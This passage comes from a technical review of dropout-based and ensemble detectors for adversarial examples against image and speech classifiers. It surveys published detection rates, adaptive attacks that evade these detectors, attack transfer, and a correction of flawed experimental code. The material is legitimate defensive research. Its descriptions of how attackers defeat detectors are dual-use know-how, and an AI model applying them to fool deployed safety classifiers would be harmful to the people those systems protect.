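They then repeated Ilyas's relabelling test, once with each network's target labels. For the two ResNets, new networks reached between 50% and 59% accuracy on ordinary test images with either set of labels, so the images contained features of both classes. The results for the ResNet and VGG pair were less consistent. With the VGG's target labels, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%, about the same as guessing.

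The explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use non-robust features and do not transfer to other networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and separates them from attacks that add or remove features of the data. A detector should catch these bugs more easily, because other networks are less likely to make the same error.

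Training can also make networks' weaknesses more alike. In adversarial training, engineers attack the network throughout training and teach it the right labels for the altered images. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 networks and found that attacks made on adversarially trained ones transferred better than attacks made on standard ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports weak transfer among standard networks and between the two kinds, but stronger transfer among adversarially trained networks. In Waseda's tests, networks made the same mistake more often when attacks transferred better. If that holds for adversarially trained networks, a group of them would be harder to fool but less likely to disagree when an attack succeeds.

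### Dropout samples and separately trained networks

Most of the evidence above comes from separately trained networks, which have much less in common than dropout samples do. At a dropout rate of 0.5, on average half of the units active in one mask are also active in any other, and the trained weights between shared units are identical. At a rate of 0.1, the overlap is 90%. A perturbation also has the same effect on the output of any layers before the first dropout layer in every sample. Dropout samples should therefore be more likely than separate networks to resist or fail together, and they should more often share a wrong label.

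Fort and colleagues compared dropout samples of a network with networks trained from different random starting weights, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They measured how often two networks gave a test image different labels, and compared this with the networks' accuracy, because inaccurate networks disagree more easily. The dropout samples' predictions stayed close to those of the original network. The separately trained networks disagreed much more at the same accuracy, and the gap widened for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

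Fort's appendix derives two limits that indicate how often two networks can disagree. On a ten-class problem, networks with 71% and 65% accuracy disagree on 53% of images if their errors are unrelated, but on only 9% if the second network's labels are the first's with some changed at random. Real networks fall between these limits, and even separately trained ones did not reach the upper limit in Fort's tests.

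The probabilities showed a similar gap on unfamiliar images. Fort's group showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how far five predictions lay from their average, using a KL-based score closely related to mutual information. The score was 0.384 for separately trained networks, but between 0.034 and 0.155 for several ways of drawing samples around one trained network. They reported no dropout figure for this test and used no adversarial images in any of their experiments, so the conclusion that dropout samples disagree less under attack is an inference, though a well-supported one.

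The difference arises because two training runs from different starting points usually produce networks that are about equally accurate but make different errors. A straight line between their weights passes through networks that perform badly. Fort and colleagues found curved paths along which accuracy stays nearly constant but predictions change substantially. Dropout samples only networks near one solution.

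Less disagreement overall does not necessarily make a worse detector, because dropout samples also agree more on clean images, and Fort's experiments do not compare clean images with attacked ones. Ensembles of separate networks also tend to be small. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that five members are common and that adding more brings diminishing returns.

### Training networks to disagree

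Instead of relying on chance differences, a defender can train them in. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained $N = 5$ networks together to agree on ordinary images and disagree on noisy ones. For an image $x$ with label $y$, and a copy $\tilde x$ with random noise added, the loss is

$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \ln p_n(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n<m} p_n(\tilde x)\cdot p_m(\tilde x)$$

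where $p_n(\tilde x)$ is the list of class probabilities from network $n$. The product in the second term is 1 if two networks are certain of the same class and 0 if they give no probability to any class in common. It penalises agreement on a noisy image even when both networks are right.

The detector uses each network's full ranking of the labels. A network's most likely label scores 0, the next scores 1, and so on. The detector adds up each label's scores over the five networks and flags the image if the lowest total exceeds a threshold. If four networks rank the label 3 first and the fifth ranks it third, that label's total is 2. This doesn't exceed the MNIST threshold of 2, so the detector doesn't flag the image.

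These are the shares of images that the ensemble flagged when the attacker had full access to its weights but attacked only its labels, not its agreement:

| Input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Random noise | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| FGSM | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 48.8% |
| DeepFool | 45.0% | 42.6% |
| C&W | 97.7% | 68.1% |

The ensemble detected FGSM at high rates, but it also flagged about a third of the images with harmless noise. A C&W attack by someone unaware of the defence lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.6% to 48.4%, while the ensemble flagged only 6.4% of the images. With a higher-confidence setting, C&W reduced accuracy to 9.6% and the ensemble flagged 7.0%, although Bagnall's team considered these changes to the images very large. Although the networks were trained to disagree on noise, they still agreed on a wrong label when the attack pushed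 them towards it strongly enough.

Bagnall and colleagues also tested an attack that raises the networks' agreement along with their error. On CIFAR-10, this cut the detection rate for BIM from 48.8% to 27.1%, but it raised the ensemble's accuracy on the attacked images from 8.0% to 26.4%. With or without this change, about half of the images were both misclassified and accepted. Giving agreement more weight cut detection to 7.9% but raised accuracy to 57.0%. The attacker gained little by raising agreement, though only because the ordinary attack already succeeded on about half of the images.

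*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) aims to make attacks transfer less between the members of an ensemble. Every network should still rank the right class first, but the networks should divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes differently. The method measures this by removing the right class from each network's output, rescaling the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1, and computing the squared volume that these vectors span. For two networks this is $\sin^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if both networks divide the remaining probability in the same way and 1 if they favour entirely different classes. If one network's second choice for a 7 is a 1 and another's is a 9, an attack that only lowers the probability of a 7 should lead them to different mistakes.

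This arrangement applies to the training images, but an attacker can move the input away from them. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also points out that the original tests did not include its own adaptive attack, which relies on transfer from a substitute network. Such an attack should fail if the training reduces transfer.

A more general objection is that combining weak defences does not necessarily produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined three combinations, two made of parts designed to work together and one made of three independent defences. An attacker who knew about the defence could defeat all three combinations with small changes to the images. Each added component gives the attacker another condition to satisfy, but a single perturbation can often satisfy several at once, as Liu's attacks on four networks also showed.

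*ATHENA* (2020) accepts that two or three weak defences cannot cover every attack, but proposes that a large and varied collection can, because its members fail on different attacks. Each member is a classifier trained on images altered by a different transformation. Dropout can produce many networks, but it cannot make them vary in this way.

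## Detection rates reported for ordinary attacks

An ordinary, or zero-knowledge, attack aims only to fool the classifier and ignores any detector. This is the easiest test for a detector, and most published detection rates for dropout disagreement come from it. Dropout-sampled networks tend to make the same errors, so the method could miss even these attacks. In the earliest experiments it usually detected them, with a clear exception for attacks that continue after the label has changed.

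### Three datasets and a control for noise

Feinman and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. They trained a convolutional network for each dataset, with a dropout rate of 0.5 in the last few layers. On untouched test images, the networks were 98.7% accurate on MNIST, 92.2% on SVHN and 82.6% on CIFAR-10. The researchers then attacked the networks with FGSM, both versions of BIM, JSMA and the L0 version of C&W. They altered only images that the network had classified correctly, because an attacker has no reason to alter an image that is already misclassified. Every attack reduced accuracy on these images to about 7% or less.

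For each attack they also made an equal number of noisy images. To match FGSM and BIM, they added random noise with the same average L2 size as the attack. To match JSMA and C&W, which push individual pixels to their minimum or maximum, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen pixels. Without this control, a detector that reacts to any alteration would appear to detect attacks specifically.

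Feinman's group first compared the dropout variance of each attacked image with that of its original and of its noisy copy. The table shows how often the attacked image had the higher variance:

| Attack | MNIST, above original | MNIST, above noisy copy | CIFAR-10, above original | CIFAR-10, above noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 99.5% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
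| BIM-B | 60.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| C&W | 98.5% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 88.2% |

Every attack except BIM-B raised the variance for most images, even compared with noise of the same size. But these percentages are not detection rates, because a detector has no original image for comparison. If an attack raises an image's variance from 0.0001 to 0.001, the image counts as a success in the table, but a detector with a threshold of 0.002 still accepts it.

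The two versions of BIM differ only in when they stop. On CIFAR-10 both reduced accuracy to 0.57%, but BIM-B's extra steps increased the average L2 distance from 0.48 to 2.14 and cut the share of images with raised variance from 83.4% to 4.0%. The share probably fell because the extra steps moved images away from the decision boundary, near which the softmax magnifies disagreement.

An attacker can get this result by running the attack longer, without knowing that a detector exists. BIM-B's changes to the images are larger than BIM-A's, but on CIFAR-10 they were smaller than FGSM's, which averaged 2.74. A detector that flags high variance would probably do worse than chance on the BIM-B images, since the network was less uncertain about nearly all of them than it had been before the attack.

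### The combined classifier

The paper's headline results are ROC-AUCs of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. They belong to a classifier that combines the dropout variance $u$ with the density score $d$ in a logistic regression, which has the form

$$P(\text{adversarial}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 u + w_2 d)}}$$

To fit the three numbers $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$, Feinman and colleagues attacked every correctly classified training image with the same methods they used in the test. They had criticised rival detectors for learning from particular attacks. That criticism also applies to their own detector, though less strongly, because a model with only three numbers cannot memorise the details of an attack. The best values still depend on which attacks the training set contains.

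The combined classifier's ROC-AUC varied considerably between attacks:

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6% | 97.2% | 82.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 81.1% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 85.5% |
| SVHN | 89.0% | 82.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

BIM-B is the clearest case where the combined result is weak evidence for detection by disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the classifier detected this attack best, although it lowered the dropout variance of nearly every image. The density score can explain this, because it fell for 98.8% of the BIM-B images. A classifier fitted to such images could also learn to flag unusually low variance, which a threshold on high variance cannot do.

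Feinman's group plotted ROC curves for the dropout score alone but did not report its AUC. The combined classifier did better than either score alone, so its results overstate what the dropout score achieved. However, the noisy images in the comparison group made the test harder. With equal numbers of normal and noisy images, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs against each group. For example, 0.95 against normal images and 0.90 against noisy ones would give 0.925.

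A rough conversion helps in comparing these results with detection rates. If the scores of attacked and untampered images follow normal distributions with the same variance, the detection rate at a false positive rate $f$ is

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a false positive rate of 5%, the three overall AUCs would then correspond to detection rates of about 66% on MNIST, 57% on SVHN and 44% on CIFAR-10. Real scores need not follow this pattern, but an AUC near 0.9 can clearly leave many attacks undetected at a usable threshold.

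### An independent replication

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the dropout detector without the density score and measured detection rates for disagreement alone. Their version detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST, at a false positive rate below 1%. It detected 75% of examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 from the L2 version of their own attack, which they ran with a target class for each image and no attempt to evade the detector.

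The result for FGSM and JSMA is better than expected from Feinman's AUCs. A detector that catches 96% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate must have an AUC of at least 0.96 × 0.99, or 0.95. Feinman's combined classifier reached only 0.906 for FGSM on MNIST, even though it also used the density score. Feinman's noisy comparison images probably account for part of the gap, and differences in the networks and attack strengths may account for more of it.

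Carlini and Wagner give no false positive rate for the 75% and 95% detection rates. The omission matters most on CIFAR-10, where their network misclassified 8.5% of clean images. Many of those images probably lie near a decision boundary and have high dropout variance, so a false positive rate below 1% would be harder to achieve there than on MNIST.

They were surprised that the detector did better on CIFAR-10, because the other detectors in their study generally did worse there. Their results for the same attack, again with no attempt at evasion, were:

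| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance | 75% detected | 95% detected |
| Classifier trained to recognise adversarial images | 98% to 98.5% detected | 70% detected, 40% false positives |
| Detector network reading the classifier's inner layers | Not given | 81% detected, 28% false positives |
| Statistical test on the first inner layer | 62% detected, 37% false positives | 56% detected, 40% false positives |

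On CIFAR-10, dropout variance had by far the highest detection rate, although an exact comparison isn't possible because the false positive rate is missing. Smith and Gal later wrote that all the defences in Carlini and Wagner's survey failed, with the partial exception of the dropout detector.

The C&W attack may have favoured the dropout detector. C&W minimises the change to each image, so its images end up only just inside the wrong class, like those of BIM-A, unless the attacker raises the margin $\kappa$. An attack that is strong because it needs only very small changes can therefore be easy to detect by disagreement. Raising $\kappa$ moves the image further into the wrong class, and the results for BIM-B suggest that this would lower the dropout variance.

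### Two studies of uncertainty without detection rates

Li and Gal showed that uncertainty rises under attack, as did Rawat and colleagues, but neither group set a threshold or reported detection rates. Both groups worked only with MNIST.

Besides the FGSM test on a 7, Li and Gal ran a targeted attack that pushed every other digit towards the label 0. It took up to 40 steps, each changing a pixel by 0.01 of the range from black to white, so a pixel could change by at most 0.4. The ordinary network confidently labelled a 7 as a 0. The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps. By the time they were confident of a 0, the image also looked like a 0 to a person, so it was no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense.

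This would be an attractive property in a classifier, since the attacker would have to change the digit itself to get a confident answer, but the evidence for it is thin. Li and Gal judged the images by eye and used predictive entropy, which may partly come from real ambiguity in an image halfway between a 7 and a 0. They also did not compare against random noise of the same size.

Rawat and colleagues tested a dropout network alongside three Bayesian networks that represent the posterior with normal distributions. They used 100 weight samples for each prediction and another 100 to calculate the gradient for FGSM. The attack therefore targeted the averaged prediction that the network uses, which is a fairer test than attacking a single set of weights. All of their uncertainty scores rose as the attack got stronger.

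FGSM images made on a separately trained convolutional network also fooled the four Bayesian networks, and their uncertainty again rose with the strength of the attack. The effect therefore does not depend on the attacker having the weights of the network under attack.

Other unfamiliar images did not always raise uncertainty. Rawat's team drew random images from a normal distribution with the same pixel averages and correlations as the MNIST training set. The dropout network classified many of them with high confidence, and the team attributed this to its convolutional design.

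They tested only FGSM, which Feng and colleagues consider too weak an attack to support a claim of good detection. The results for BIM-B images show that the outcome can be quite different when an attack takes many steps and continues after the image is misclassified.

### Cats and dogs, and a correction

Smith and Gal also tested the method on more realistic images, using photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new fully connected layer. The detector ran 20 passes, and the sampled networks could differ only in how they weighted the same final features.

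The attacks were FGSM, BIM and a version of BIM with momentum, which had recently won a competition for adversarial attacks. They could change each pixel by at most 5 or 10 levels out of 255. As in Feinman's experiments, the comparison group contained both normal and noisy images.

| Attack | Largest change | Labels changed | AUC, predictive entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
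| BIM | 5 | 90.0% | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| BIM | 10 | 91.7% | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| BIM with momentum | 5 | 91.7% | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| BIM with momentum | 10 | 90.7% | 0.053 | 0.661 |
| FGSM | 5 | 56.3% | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| FGSM | 10 | 54.7% | 0.480 | 0.529 |

When Smith and Gal counted only the attacks that changed the label, the best AUC for mutual information rose slightly to 0.733, but its AUCs for FGSM fell to 0.497 and 0.491, no better than guessing.

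An AUC of 0.07 for entropy means that a random normal photograph had higher entropy than a random attacked one 93% of the time, so the network was usually more confident about the attacked photographs. Smith and Gal suggested that many of the normal photographs were ambiguous to the network. They concluded that only mutual information gave a useful AUC.

An AUC of 0.73 is modest even at face value. Under the normal-distribution assumption used above, it corresponds to catching about 22% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. A rule that flagged unusually *low* entropy would have had an AUC of about 0.93 on the BIM images, but it would depend on the attack running well past the decision boundary. An attacker could defeat it by stopping at the boundary.

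In 2024, Feng and colleagues examined the code behind the experiment and found three errors:

- **Batch normalisation.** The code left the normalisation layers in training mode and processed the clean, noisy and attacked images separately. The score could therefore reflect which group an image belonged to instead of the network's uncertainty about it.
- **Noisy images.** The code clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, although the images used a scale of 0 to 255. This reduced most pixels to 0 or 1 and made the noisy images look much alike. The network had very little epistemic uncertainty about them.
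- **A repeated softmax.** The network already produced probabilities, but the attack software applied the softmax again. With two classes, this turns probabilities of 1 and 0 into 0.73 and 0.27. Feng and colleagues say that such flattening weakens the attack.

The clipping error alone could have produced most of the apparent success. If half of the comparison group are noisy images that always score below the attacked ones, and the detector does no better than chance at telling attacked images from normal ones, the AUC is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. This is close to the best result that Smith and Gal reported. Feng's group found that the clipping had an even larger effect after they corrected the normalisation.

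Feng and colleagues then repeated the test with all the errors corrected and measured accuracy as they rejected the most uncertain images first. For the ten-step PGD attack, the weakest they tried, accuracy stayed essentially flat instead of rising, so detection was no better than random. Mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues reported accuracy curves instead of an ROC-AUC and warned that the two measures cannot be compared directly, so there is no corrected figure to compare with 0.73.

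The correction removes the main evidence that mutual information detects attacks on realistic photographs. It does not affect the mathematics of the score or the tests with blended digits. It also does not contradict the 95% that Carlini and Wagner measured on CIFAR-10, because the tests differ in ways that should matter. PGD runs for all ten steps even after the label has changed, whereas C&W is designed to find the smallest change that works. The cats-and-dogs network also had only one dropout layer, just before its output.

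The number of classes also differs. A classifier of cats and dogs has only one wrong label for each photograph, so its weight samples can give different labels only if the attack fails to fool some of them. A two-class problem is therefore a particularly hard test for a method that depends on disagreement.

### Speech recognition

Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020), in *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, applied the method to DeepSpeech, an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system from Mozilla. The basic attack, an audio version of C&W, adds a faint sound to a recording. A listener hears nearly the same words as before, but the system transcribes them as "okay google unlock phone and delete files".

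A speech recogniser has no short list of class probabilities to compare between passes, and with dropout on, its transcripts can differ in length. Jayashankar and colleagues therefore used the edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into another. They ran 50 passes and found the transcript with the smallest total distance to all the others:

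$$\hat y = \arg\min_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_{50}\}} \sum_{i=1}^{50} d(y, y_i)$$

This central transcript replaces the average that an image detector would use. If three passes give "turn left", "turn left" and "turn lift", the central transcript is "turn left" and the distances from it are 0, 0 and 1. The detector computes four statistics that describe the size and spread of the 50 distances, and feeds them to a trained linear classifier.

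They compared this with a threshold on the variance of the character probabilities, the most direct extension of Feinman's score. Each cell gives the accuracy at telling original from attacked recordings, followed by the ROC-AUC:

| Attack | Variance of probabilities | Distances between transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic attack on speech | 83.3%, 0.85 | 96.5%, 0.92 |
| Attack that survives noise reduction | 75.5%, 0.84 | 88.5%, 0.93 |
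| Attack hidden beneath louder sounds | 91.0%, 0.82 | 92.0%, 0.95 |
| Basic attack on city noises | 90.4%, 0.91 | 93.9%, 0.94 |

In every row, comparing whole transcripts worked better than comparing probabilities. One likely reason is that the attacker needs the network to transcribe an entire sentence as intended. Jayashankar and colleagues observed that attacked recordings tend to produce wrong or garbled text when dropout is on, so even a small disturbance to the network can spoil the attack.

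Some of the reservations about Feinman's results also apply to these. The speech tests used only 500 recordings, 30% of them for testing, and the classifier was trained on attacked recordings. For the first three rows, though, the training attacks were a variant designed to withstand dropout, so they differed from the attacks used in testing. Accuracy also combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, so it is less informative than a detection rate at a stated false positive rate.

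Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. A simpler detector, which only applied a threshold to the spread of the transcript distances, had an accuracy of 96.5% on the basic attack but an AUC of 0.82. With equal numbers of original and attacked recordings, that accuracy implies an AUC of at least 0.93. The test set may have been unbalanced, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact values.

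The dropout rate had a large effect on detection. DeepSpeech uses a rate of 0.05 in training. At rates of 0.04 or less, original and attacked recordings produced very similar distances. Against the basic attack, the classifier based on transcript distances was 76.7% accurate at 0.05 and 96.5% accurate at 0.1. The best results came at twice the training rate, which is hard to justify on the Bayesian reading because masks drawn at 0.1 are not samples from the approximate posterior that training fitted at 0.05. The detector seems to work mainly by disturbing the network enough to break a fragile attack while leaving ordinary speech recognisable.

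The score that works best may also differ between speech and images. Jayashankar and colleagues mention concurrent work on audio attacks that tested a dropout variance similar to theirs and got better results with entropy.

### How many alarms are true

If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is adversarial, and the detector has a detection rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are true is

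$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and one in every 1,000 inputs is adversarial. Out of a million inputs, it catches 950 of the 1,000 adversarial ones and wrongly flags 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only 950 of its 50,900 alarms, or about 2%, are true.

Carlini and Wagner measured 96% detection and 1% false positives for FGSM and JSMA on MNIST. At the same rate of attack, these better figures would mean that about 9% of alarms were true. For half of the alarms to be true at 95% detection, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Measuring a rate that low requires a large test set, because it amounts to only ten false alarms among the 10,000 test images in MNIST.

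Running the detector again on flagged inputs would remove few false alarms. A clean image usually triggers the alarm because the network's prediction for it is uncertain, and another set of dropout masks will give it much the same score. Two runs would reduce a 5% false positive rate to 0.25% only if their errors were independent. Some of these false alarms are still useful, since the network is also more likely to misclassify an image when the sampled networks disagree about it.

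Alarms are more reliable when attacks are common. If one input in ten is adversarial, the same detector with 95% detection and 5% false positives produces alarms that are correct about 68% of the time. A service that attackers probe constantly could act on each alarm, while one that is rarely attacked would need a response that inconveniences users little, such as asking for another photograph.

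## Detection rates under stronger attacks

An attacker who knows about a dropout detector can evade it almost every time. The detector Carlini and Wagner had rebuilt in 2017 caught 75% of their MNIST examples and 95% of their CIFAR-10 examples when the attack did not account for it. They then gave the attacker knowledge of everything except the dropout masks the detector would draw. The adaptive attack looks for a change that fools the network under many masks at once, so that the sampled networks agree on the wrong label. It succeeded 98% of the time, reducing the detection rate to about 2%.

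The first adaptive attack was much less effective than the later one, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The detector was the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the design of the attack. The detection rate against one adaptive attack is therefore only an upper limit on the rate against the best one.

### The cost of evasion

Evading the detector required larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the mean L2 distance rose about 80%, from 2.05 to 3.68. A distance of 2.05 corresponds to turning about four black pixels fully white, and 3.68 to turning 13 or 14 white. Carlini and Wagner wrote that changes of the larger size approach the point where a person would notice them.

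On CIFAR-10 the mean distance rose to 1.1, which they reported as five times the baseline. (It is 6.5 times the 0.169 they measured on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.) The change was still invisible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a distance of 1.1 spread evenly over them shifts each one by about 5 levels out of 255.

Most of the other detectors in their study cost an attacker with perfect knowledge far less. The table gives the mean L2 distance of successful attacks:

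| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Classifier with an extra class for adversarial images | 2.26 | Less than 5% above baseline |
| Separate network trained to recognise adversarial images | 2.31 | Less than 5% above baseline |
| Detector network reading the classifier's inner layers | Not given | 0.227 |
| Density score | 3.81 | Failed without any evasion |
| Dropout variance | 3.68 | 1.1 |

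The paper calls the dropout detector's distance of 3.68 the largest that any of the defences required, although it reports a slightly larger one for the density score. But the density score did not work at all on CIFAR-10, so dropout was the only one of these defences that greatly increased the distance an attack needed on both datasets.

### Why it was "not completely broken"

Carlini and Wagner concluded that an informed attacker could defeat all ten defences they examined, but they called the dropout detector the only one that was not completely broken. Their reason was that random masks remove most of the advantage of knowing a network's weights, because the attacker still has to fool many possible networks. Without the masks, an attacker who knows the weights can normally fool a network with a much smaller change than one who has to transfer an attack from another network. On CIFAR-10,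 transferable examples needed about four times the distortion of ordinary ones.

Another test used an attacker with limited knowledge, who had a dropout network trained on different data but not the defender's weights. On MNIST, 90% of the adversarial examples made on the attacker's network also fooled the defender's. Raising their mean distance from the original images by 15%, to 4.23, increased this to 98%.

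The 90% transfer rate shows that the adaptive examples did not depend on one particular set of weights, so keeping the weights secret would have protected the defender very little. The same kind of test on an undefended MNIST network reached 98% at a mean distance of 5.1, so the detector did not appear to make transfer attacks any harder. This comparison is loose because the two figures come from different attacks.

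High transfer also weakens the case for replacing dropout samples with separately trained networks. Liu's targeted attacks on a single ImageNet network rarely produced the chosen label on other networks, which would leave plenty of disagreement to detect. Examples that stay adversarial under many dropout masks apparently transfer much better, at least on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner still considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work, and thought it might detect adversarial examples if someone found a way to eliminate transfer.

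### Accuracy after rejecting uncertain images

Feng and colleagues call their rejection score average selective accuracy. A perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and the worst possible detector scores 12.5%.

Accuracy follows a curve as the rejection rate rises, but the highest and lowest values on the published scale are based on a straight line. Suppose the network labels 100 clean images correctly and 100 attacked images wrongly. After a perfect detector rejects 50 of the 200 images, 100 of the remaining 150 are right, which is 66.7%, while the straight line gives 75%. The exact limits are about 85% and 15%, so the low scores below are slightly worse than they look on the published scale.

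The attacker had full access to the network, but both FGSM and the iterated attack, PGD, were designed only to lower its accuracy. The table gives the scores for the dropout networks and for random rejection, the latter calculated from the networks' accuracy. Random rejection is included because an attack that leaves some labels correct raises any detector's score.

| Dataset | FGSM, random rejection | FGSM, dropout | PGD, random rejection | PGD, dropout |
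|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.8% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 24.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55.7% | 75.3% | 49.2% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.3% | 77.0% | 49.2% | 22.9% |

Against FGSM, dropout clearly beat random rejection on all three datasets, though its 77.0% on CIFAR-10 is less impressive because random rejection scored 60.3%. Against PGD, dropout did much worse than random rejection on all three, so a threshold strict enough to reject most attacks would also have rejected most clean images.

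Attacking accuracy alone had already removed most of the warning signal, and an attack that also targeted uncertainty made little further difference. The scores under this attack were 27.3% on MNIST, 28.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 19.7% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the detector did slightly better than it had against PGD.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) retained more of its ability to detect adversarial examples. It scored 63.2% on MNIST under PGD and 60.2% when the attack also targeted uncertainty. Both scores are closer to random rejection than to perfect detection.

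In a further test, the attacker altered images from outside the training data to make the network certain about them. Networks trained on MNIST were tested on clothing, those trained on Fashion-MNIST on digits, and those trained on CIFAR-10 on house numbers. No label could be right for these images, so the score depended mainly on whether the network rejected them before it rejected its own test images. Dropout scored 83.9%, 77.1% and 77.5% on the three tasks before the attack, and 20.0%, 21.4% and 15.3% after it. The last score is about the lowest possible, because the CIFAR-10 network was more certain about nearly all of the altered house numbers than about the kinds of pictures it had been trained on.

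Three features of the benchmark limit what it says about dropout detectors in general:

- **Dropout rate.** The networks used a rate of 0.1 throughout, while Feinman's used 0.5 in the last layers. A low rate makes the samples more alike, and in the speech experiments a higher rate improved detection considerably.
- **Score.** The benchmark used predictive entropy, which isn't a direct measure of disagreement, although Feng's group had found no advantage for mutual information when they re-examined Smith and Gal's experiment.
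- **Size of the change.** The detection tests used only the standard limits on each pixel, which are large enough to make ordinary networks fail almost completely.

### Why the early rates were so high

The early detection rates are compatible with these results because the attacks push images different distances into the wrong class. Suppose the wrong class's logit exceeds the right class's by an amount that is normally distributed over the dropout masks, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. About 40% of the masks then still give the right class the higher logit, and the disagreement is obvious. If the mean is 6, only about one mask in 740 does so, and 50 passes will usually all predict the wrong class.

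The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack produces images that are just inside the wrong class. Many of the high early detection rates come from attacks like this. To evade the detector, an attack must move the image further. The estimated distance increases from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, and it increases to 1.1 on CIFAR-10.

The limits in Feng's benchmark were loose enough that PGD could move an image as far from the original as an evasive attack would, even though PGD ignored the uncertainty score. Changing every MNIST pixel by the permitted 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, more than twice the 3.68 that evasion required. The CIFAR-10 limit of 8 levels out of 255 allows a distance of 1.74, compared with the 1.1 required for evasion.

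These distances may also explain why the detector did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which surprised Carlini and Wagner. On MNIST, their ordinary adversarial examples were more than half as far from the original images as evasion required. On CIFAR-10 they were a fifth as far or less, which could have made the sampled networks more likely to disagree. This explanation is inferred from averages, and neither study measured it directly.

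The size of the change only partly explains how easily an attack is detected. In Feng's tests, FGSM images were much easier to detect than PGD images, although both attacks worked under the same limits. FGSM's single step often leads to a region where the sampled networks still disagree, while PGD corrects its direction at each step and ends up where they agree on a wrong class. Feinman's two versions of BIM produced the same contrast on CIFAR-10.

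The missing experiment would measure one dropout network's detection rate as the permitted change to the input grows. Feng and colleagues varied this limit when testing classification and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks when it was small, but they left its effect on detection to future research. The results would show how small a change must be for disagreement to be a useful warning.

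### Gaussian processes

Dropout's poor approximation of the posterior could explain these failures. Attacking a Gaussian process classifier is one way to examine this. Such a classifier places a probability distribution directly on functions instead of on a network's weights, and a Bayesian neural network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. A Gaussian process's uncertainty also changes smoothly with the input, while a dropout network's has holes and sudden jumps.

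The first results were mixed even against attackers who ignored the uncertainty. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) tested two-class problems from spam, malware and MNIST. Ordinary attacks usually shifted the uncertainty of their Gaussian processes. The detector rejected inputs whose variance or average output lay outside the range covering 95% of clean data, so it could also flag unusually low variance. It worked quite well on spam except against the Carlini-Wagner attacks, gave mixed results on MNIST 1s versus 9s, and did not work well on malware or on 3s versus 8s. They left attackers who adapt to the detector for later research.

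In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) tested an attacker who knew the Gaussian process fully. The attacker aimed for a wrong label with 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than the original input had. The attack succeeded for every input, although the confidence often fell just short of the target.

Keeping the uncertainty low required almost no additional change to the image. On the task of telling a 3 from an 8, the average size of the change was 0.029 when the attacker wanted only a confident mistake and 0.030 when the uncertainty also had to stay low. For a 1 and a 9, it was 0.053 in both cases. The increase for dropout on MNIST was much larger, at 80%, but it was measured from a different baseline. The Carlini-Wagner baseline only had to cross the decision boundary, whereas Grosse's already required high confidence.

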